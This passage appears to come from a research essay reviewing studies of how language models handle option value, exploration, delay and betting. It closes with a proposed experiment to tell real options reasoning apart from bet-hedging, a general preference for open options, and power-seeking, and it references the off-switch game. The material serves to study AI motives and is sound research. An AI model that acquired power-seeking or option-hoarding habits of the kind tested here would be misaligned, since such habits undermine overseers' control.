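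Opus 4.8 departs from the theory in another way, by often paying for inspections that wouldn't change its decision. It inspected in 85 per cent of cases where the problem could only be negligible, even though it usually went ahead after finding such a problem. Nearly all the models' explanations appealed to expected value, so they don't help to distinguish the models.

Training can reduce this kind of overspending. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model had to choose one of 14 candidates and could inspect each one first for a fee. It found the best candidate early but still inspected all the others, at a total cost of 134, and finished with a net score of −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27 in total, chose the same candidate and finished with 66.29.

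When models can get information only by acting, they tend to make the opposite mistake and explore too little. The standard test is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent can learn each option's average payoff only by trying it. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models as often defaulting to short-sighted choices that already seem good. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on worse choices unless explicitly instructed to explore.

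Irrelevant details can change how much models explore. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that giving the choices meaningful names reduced exploration, which improved performance when the names matched the payoffs and severely hurt it when they didn't. Models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive but otherwise equivalent.

A general preference for open options should show up when a model can choose its own goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing six potions. Players could choose which potion to attempt and gained nothing by learning more than one recipe. People gradually explored the recipes anyway, while most of the models either found one that worked and kept repeating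 it or performed surprisingly badly. Repeating one recipe was a reasonable way to succeed, since players didn't know they would later be tested on all the potions, but an agent that collected options for their own sake would have tried to learn more recipes.

### Waiting and betting

There is less evidence on waiting. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a game in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box immediately or open one first to check it, which reduces the prize's value. With two boxes and an 80 per cent chance that the prize is in the first, the agent should check if the prize would keep 90 per cent of its value and commit if it would keep only 70 per cent. Even small language models could reason about this trade-off in the game, but models struggled to account for the downsides of checking in more realistic tasks.

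Models that bargain seem to underestimate the cost of delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models took an average of 2.98 rounds to reach an agreement, compared with 1.25 for an ideal bargainer. They obtained 95.4 per cent of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay, but only 66.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 96.4 per cent for the ideal bargainer. The models gained little from the extra rounds, so their delay does not count as patience.

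Two studies of optimal stopping concern models' abilities rather than their inclinations. Qian (2026), in *Auditing LLM Program Search for Bermudan Stopping with Primal–Dual Certificates*, had language models write programs that decide when to exercise a financial option. The best programs came close to a standard method but didn't consistently beat it, and in the simplest cases the standard method was already about as good as possible. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Venture Capital Exit Timing After IPO?* (2026), a model recommended when investors should sell their shares, but its instructions included real options reasoning.

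*KellyBench* (2026), a test of repeated betting on football, reports that nearly every model discussed Kelly's betting rule, but that many then bet flat amounts or round numbers instead of following it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating its bets but never managed to use it, and it accidentally staked 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) compared six models with a fixed bet of $10 and with a choice of any bet from $5 to $100. Bankruptcy rates were 0 to 3.1 per cent with the fixed bet and 5 to 72 per cent with the choice. The range included $10, so a good decision maker could not have done worse with the wider choice. Models that could choose their bets raised the share of their money at risk by 58 per cent after a loss and by 28 per cent after a win. Under Kelly's rule, the share depends on the odds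 and not on the last result.

Overall, models respond sensibly to large differences in cost and severity, but much less reliably to probability, delay and risk. No published experiment appears to test whether they wait longer before an irreversible investment when its payoff becomes more uncertain. The project example would be a simple way to test this. With payoffs of 120 and 60, an agent that will learn the payoff should wait unless delay destroys more than half of the project's value. That threshold rises to two-thirds with payoffs of 140 and 40.

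### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose an agent has to write a report using one of two data sources. Source A is equally likely to be worth 80 or 40 points, and source B is certainly worth 50. The agent has access to both, but has to pay 2 points to keep B. If it will learn A's value before writing, it should use A when A is worth 80 and B otherwise, for an average of

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65.

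Without B, the agent would average 60, so B is worth up to 5. If the agent won't learn A's value, it should use A anyway, so B is worth nothing. The agent also shouldn't give anything up to keep B if it can get B back later without loss, or if it has already delivered the report.

The table shows which agents should pay the 2 points. Giving up B is permanent except in the fourth column.

| Explanation | Will learn A's value | Won't learn it | Will learn it, and can regain B for free | Has delivered the report |
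|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real options or quasi-option value | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bet-hedging (with different payoffs) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| General preference for open options | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate persistence with the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dislike of losing anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent in the last row behaves like many of the people in Shin and Ariely's game, who kept returning to doors they could have restored for free.

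For the bet-hedging row, suppose each round's result multiplies the agent's total, A is worth 100 or 20, and the agent can divide its work between the sources. Even if the agent learns nothing, its total grows fastest in the long run if it gives a third of its work to A and the rest to B. An agent that maximises its expected total would use only A.

To test the power-seeking theorems, experimenters would have to vary the agents' goals. They could randomly assign each agent a source and tell it that its user prefers that source. If access to B were free, no agent would lose by keeping it. If access had a price, only agents whose users prefer B by a large enough margin should pay, whether or not they expect to learn anything. An agent like the robot in the off-switch game should also pay to let the user overrule its choice of source, but only if the user knows something about the sources that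 the agent doesn't.

Varying the uncertainty in A's value while keeping its average at 60 would test whether an agent responds to volatility. If A is worth either 100 or 20, keeping B available becomes worth up to 15 to an agent that will learn A's value before choosing. If A is worth either 65 or 55, keeping B available is worth nothing, because the agent would use A either way. An agent that pays the same amount in the original test and both variations isn't calculating option value.

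Unclear instructions could produce any of these patterns, so in half of the runs the experimenters should tell the agent plainly that it is free to give up B. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and unintended nudges are easy to overlook. The experimenters should also vary the number of turns between the instructions and the offer, in case momentum affects the choice.

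An agent that never gives anything up to keep its options open may not be looking ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats limited planning as an alternative to preference in explaining why a model departs from the best choice. Experimenters could check for limited planning by asking a separate copy of the model what B is worth in each version.

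If a model kept B in every condition, researchers would still need to find out whether it picked up the habit from human text or from later training on tasks. They could run the same test before and after that later training. A habit that was present beforehand would suggest imitation, while one that appeared only afterwards would suggest that the rewards in training produced it.
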